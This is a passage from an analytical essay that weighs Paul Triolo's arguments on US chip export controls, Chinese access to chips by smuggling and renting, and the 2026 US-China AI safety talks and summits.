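Clusters also don't solve the chip shortage, because each one needs thousands of chips. Triolo himself said in July that Huawei, chip start-ups and the big internet companies were all competing for SMIC's limited capacity. He had heard in China that SMIC cut one start-up's promised share of wafers after a larger company offered more money.

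### Rare earths

Triolo counts China's retaliation among the harms of the controls. By late 2024 Beijing had tightened exports of gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, and in April 2025 it began to require licences for heavy rare earths and magnets. Chipmakers need these materials because they etch chips with plasma, an electrically charged gas, in chambers lined with the rare earth yttrium, and control the plasma with rare-earth magnets. In July 2026 Triolo pointed to Japanese companies running out of critical materials after China cut them off in January. His firm helps clients with the licences, so he knows this problem well and earns money from it.

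Triolo blames the US export controls for all of this, which goes too far. Beijing announced the April 2025 licensing two days after President Trump's sweeping new tariffs, so the chip controls were at most one of the causes. China could also use its hold on rare earths in a dispute unrelated to chips. Still, anyone who wants to tighten the controls should expect Beijing to use that hold again, and Triolo is right that the damage would reach far beyond AI.

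### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have had far more American computing power than the rules were supposed to allow. Pensalwar cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. She also cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which attributes a quarter of China's AI compute to remote access, mainly through data centres in other countries. The estimates may overlap, so adding them could count some compute twice.

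Triolo seems to have underestimated the smuggling. In November 2024 he wrote that the number of diverted chips appeared small and was unlikely to meet developers' need for a reliable supply of tens of thousands. Some of the chips in Epoch's total probably arrived later, but that total amounts to a third of China's compute.

He has been more open about rented chips. In the WAIC report he mentions an allegation that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. He expected Moonshot to keep training its main models on Nvidia chips if it could get thousands of Blackwells. Graylin likewise heard that China's frontier training still relied largely on Blackwell-class hardware abroad.

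The small gap between American and Chinese models is weaker evidence for Triolo's view that the controls achieved little if Chinese companies trained those models on American chips. The gap would then reflect weak enforcement more than China's ability to do without the chips. Supporters of the controls can also argue that the weakness of Huawei's chips, and the engineering time Chinese developers spend adapting to them, are what Washington intended. Graylin cites congressional projections that China won't make a chip as good as the H200 until 2028.

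Graylin thinks the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". He agrees with the supporters that China hasn't fully escaped the controls at the frontier, but also with Triolo that the workarounds are now well established, so further tightening would achieve less and have greater drawbacks.

Stricter enforcement would be a better test of who is right. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported for NPR that the November rule closes the remote access loophole. Pensalwar thinks the rule closes only part of the loophole, because Commerce will license chip shipments but not renting. The House voted 369 to 22 in January for the Remote Access Security Act, which would cover renting too, but the Senate hasn't passed it. If Washington cut off both smuggling and renting, and Chinese models still kept pace, Triolo's case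 would be much stronger.

### His July 2026 estimates

Triolo roughly estimated the gap between Chinese and American models at two or three months, based largely on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which matched Anthropic's Fable on some benchmarks. He said the size of the gap depended on the benchmarks used. Others have reached similar conclusions without giving a figure. In August, Goujon and colleagues at Rhodium Group rated the two countries at parity in models. In October, the professor Rakesh Kumar, who also thinks the controls spurred China's chip industry, called Chinese models "very, very close" to American ones, as Gordon reported in *'I told you so'* (2026).

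There doesn't seem to be a later measurement that would settle the question. OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in the autumn, so the gap may have grown since July even if Triolo was right then.

A lead of a few months may also matter more than Triolo thinks. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as central to the debate about how the controls should change next. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a short lead could turn into a long one. Triolo, who rejects the idea of an AI race, expects more gradual progress.

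Triolo also estimated that SMIC might double its advanced capacity within six months, a period that runs until January 2027. No good public figure is available yet to check this against. Even if SMIC processes twice as many wafers, the number of working AI chips will depend on its yields. Those are hard for outsiders to learn, partly because China's chip industry association warned insiders in 2024 not to share technical information with the media or outside consultants.

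## What does Triolo think the US and China can agree on about AI risk?

Triolo thinks the US and China could agree on a few things that neither should do with AI, and on how to handle a crisis, even while they compete over chips and models. He doesn't expect them to sign an arms control treaty for AI. He worries most about criminals and terrorists getting hold of powerful models, and he thinks treating AI as a race stops the two governments from dealing with that threat together.

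### Why he rejects the AI race

Triolo and Alvin Graylin made this case in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*, published in MIT Technology Review in January 2025. They wrote that American officials had first talked about winning mainly in economic terms. OpenAI and Anthropic then took up the theme of "beating China", apparently to align themselves with the incoming Trump administration. Triolo developed the argument later that year in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review.

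The essay argues against the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in AI so large that the country holding it could dominate all the others. On the AI Proem podcast in July 2026, Triolo said that any country would gain that kind of power gradually, not overnight.

Triolo thinks governments that believe in the race anyway will come to distrust each other. Washington might ban Chinese open-weight models, for example, and Beijing might stop its companies from releasing them to avoid helping American developers. The two governments would then not work together to keep dangerous capabilities away from malicious groups.

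The essay also warns of war. Since neither government could be sure how close the other was to a breakthrough, one of them might attack the other's data centres. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips for American models, because it thought, rightly or wrongly, that the United States was about to win.

In a late 2024 essay that Triolo quotes at length, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in AI. The coalition would build AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually its adversaries would be better off accepting that offer than competing.

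Triolo described this on the podcast as a plan to force regime change in China, which is harsher than the passage he quotes. His better point is that Amodei warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The two mainly disagree about how Beijing would react to falling far behind. Amodei hopes it would take the deal, while Triolo thinks it would first try to stop whoever was ahead.

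Amodei's case gets stronger if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose one country is three months ahead when its AI makes its researchers ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too, so the lead would be decisive only if the leader could use those three months to do something its rival couldn't undo.

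Triolo said in July that self-improvement was already "part of the landscape", because models were improving the software around them without human help. He didn't explain why progress would still be gradual, so this part of his argument is weak. His warning about war doesn't depend on it, though, because if a short lead is worth more, the country that is behind has more reason to attack before it is too late.

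Triolo also thinks the race could end with governments taking over AI companies. In his June 2026 Cairo Review article, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, he asks what would make a government decide that a frontier lab was too important to leave in private hands. The US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic over military use of AI had made this a public question earlier in the year. In July he said some degree of nationalisation would have to happen, and mentioned talk of the US government taking a stake in OpenAI. His 2025 essay suggests this worries him because, if each government backed one or two companies in a race, those companies would become targets for the other side.

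### From Mythos to the May summit

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call this the turning point for talks with China. Anthropic set up a programme to help organisations protect their systems against attacks that exploit such flaws. The programme grew to 150 members in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

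Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks after the announcement and agreed to start government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the US had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society published Triolo and Graylin's roadmap in June.

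Triolo credits the agreement to both Mythos and Fable, but only Mythos came before the summit. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous cyber and biology requests, on 9 June. Three days later, the US government used export controls to restrict foreign access to both models because, according to Triolo and Graylin, it feared that foreign adversaries would get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew Fable entirely. By mid-July, the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

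Fable may still have made the talks seem more urgent. Triolo said in July that these models had left the Chinese government "kind of freaked out". But the May agreement weakens his claim that a race rules out cooperation, because the two countries were competing hard when they agreed to talk. By his own account, they agreed because a new model had alarmed them.

### Why the talks could stall

Triolo and Graylin's roadmap is mostly about what could go wrong after the leaders have agreed to talk. They describe an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments: the people who know how to test a frontier model lack the power to act on the results, and the people with power don't know how to test one. In Washington, they found the necessary skills and powers scattered across several bodies:

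| US body | What it brings | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The government's largest pool of experts in testing frontier models | Power to demand access or block a release |
| Energy Department and its nuclear security agency | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024 | A place in the new federal review, which focuses on cyberattacks |
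| National Security Agency | Expertise in cyber attack and defence, and a lot of influence | An easy role in early talks with China, because it is a spy agency |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordination of cyber policy | A mandate centred on evaluating models |
| Treasury | Closeness to the president and leadership of the talks | A large staff or a traditional role in AI policy |

The best example of the problem is CAISI, which has little political standing even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI all let it evaluate their advanced models. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out a new executive order. The order invites, but does not require, developers to give the government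 up to 30 days of early access to a model so that agencies can test its cyber abilities.

Triolo and Graylin go too far when they call American authority over frontier models "basically non-existent". The government had the power to take a model off the market, and used it against Fable within three days of the release. But it lacked a settled way to decide when a model was dangerous enough to justify that, which supports their point about expertise.

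Triolo and Graylin also blame the failure of the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, on the gap between expertise and authority, which they see in Beijing too. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Triolo and Graylin write that neither side sent institutions with both technical skill and authority over frontier models. MacCarthy and Schonander write instead that the Americans did bring technical experts, but that China sent political and foreign policy officials and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that earlier efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or fell apart over unrelated disputes.

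Staffing may explain why Geneva achieved little, but it explains less convincingly why the channel then disappeared. Triolo says the Trump administration took office wanting innovation and played down governance, so better-qualified delegates might not have saved the talks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Triolo and Graylin called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached by June 2026.

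Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, thinks the new talks could go better than the earlier ones. Triolo and Graylin also see better conditions for bringing in technical experts, but they expect progress to take at least one or two years. They imagine a loose, layered arrangement in which technical bodies would compare how they evaluate models, and security officials and diplomats would oversee that work. The two governments would also take small steps to build trust, beginning with the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons. If all went very well, they might move on to self-improving AI and loss of control.

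Triolo and Graylin think chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be an easier place to begin than cyberattacks, because neither government wants knowledge of such weapons to spread. Cyberattacks are awkward to discuss because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and of training models on the outputs of American ones. But what Mythos could do to software alarmed both governments, so the talks can't avoid cyber for long.

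Even comparing tests could be hard. The US keeps its new cyber benchmark secret, partly because the thresholds might reveal what its own agencies can do. Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to assess its safety, but officials in Washington can easily take that as a request for American technology.

### How much to ask for

MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo as wanting the talks to produce a "crisis management mechanism". The two governments would set red lines on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft, and use by third parties such as terrorists.

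MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks for too much too soon. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share how they test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions. The experts would start with a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Red lines could come later, once the two sides had built some trust.

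Their approach borrows from Sheehan's (2026) proposal for "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would test its models and adopt safeguards for its own reasons, whatever the other did. This rules out a deal in which Washington sells better chips in return for Beijing's promise of more safety, a trade MacCarthy and Schonander reject outright.

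Triolo was more open to linking the two subjects in his 2025 essay. He suggested that the US could build confidence by easing some controls, such as those on hardware for running trained models. Washington later allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, but it asked for a share of the revenue rather than promises on safety.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that the US should seek more from Beijing, through agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with modest limits on American capabilities. He would keep export controls out of the talks while tightening them to preserve the largest possible US lead. He doesn't think this would prevent cooperation on safety.

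Beijing seems to have little reason to accept limits on its AI from a government that is also trying to keep it behind. One Chinese expert, whose conditions were summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China, wants exchanges on testing and incident reporting to be mutual. She says China would not let the US bring it under rules that Washington had written alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to treat civilian AI as a security threat. Some of her preferred topics, such as cyberattacks, crisis communication and red lines for nuclear command, are close to Triolo's.

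The crisis mechanism is less controversial than the red lines. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when the scope stays narrow and both sides find them useful. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes binding commitments but supports channels for managing crises, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Triolo's plan would therefore have more support if he treated the red lines as a later step.

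One of his earlier proposals also works against his main aim. In 2025 he wanted the whole industry to move towards open models, so that governments would have less reason to fear what their rivals were hiding. But open models would also reach the criminals and terrorists he worries about. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, users can change an open model without the developer's knowledge, and nobody has yet worked out how to keep its safeguards in place.

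### What the governments agreed in autumn 2026

The US and China held the first round of their AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication under* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. They agreed to hold another round by November and to create a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence" in its account of the same agreement, *Urgent* (2026).

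In a 2026 report on the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the US and Chinese governments to go further and consider slowing the development of the most advanced models. Triolo had said in July that nobody would agree to a pause, partly because it would be hard to decide when to end it.

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel, how serious an incident had to be to prompt a warning, or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

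Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said one result was that both leaders agreed neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

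That covers far more than the nuclear promise of 2024, but it is vaguer. A human could be "involved" by approving a list of targets that an AI had chosen seconds earlier. It also depends on Bessent's description, and he did not say how either side would check the other's compliance.

Triolo got part of what he wanted. The incident channel could become a crisis mechanism, and the military promise relates to one of his red lines. The leaders don't appear to have set red lines on cyberattacks, biosecurity or model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander were a little too pessimistic about the crisis mechanism, since the leaders agreed to a channel within about ten weeks of their article. But they were right that red lines would take longer.

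The Shenzhen meeting is also evidence against Triolo's 2025 claim that US policy on AI and China would continue to block progress on international safety rules. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met, and they still reached an agreement on military AI. McGuire could fairly cite this as evidence that chip controls and safety agreements can coexist, but the evidence is weak because the agreement required little of either side. Beijing might be less willing to open its models to testing, or to limit what its companies build, while Washington is adding restrictions.

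The roadmap's warning about institutions has proved more accurate. Triolo and Graylin wrote that support from leaders without agencies able to follow through "produces a channel rather than a process". By early December the governments had announced a channel but hadn't said which experts would run it. It isn't clear whether the separate round of AI talks planned for November took place.

Triolo doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the autumn agreements. In July he called the dialogue "the last chance" for the two governments to recognise a shared threat, and said the next couple of months would be critical. He recalled hearing that the head of an American lab thought the best hope was an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, which would force governments to act. But in 2025 he had written that the following year's AI summit in India "could be a last chance" to revive global safety talks,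 so his deadlines should be treated with some caution. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
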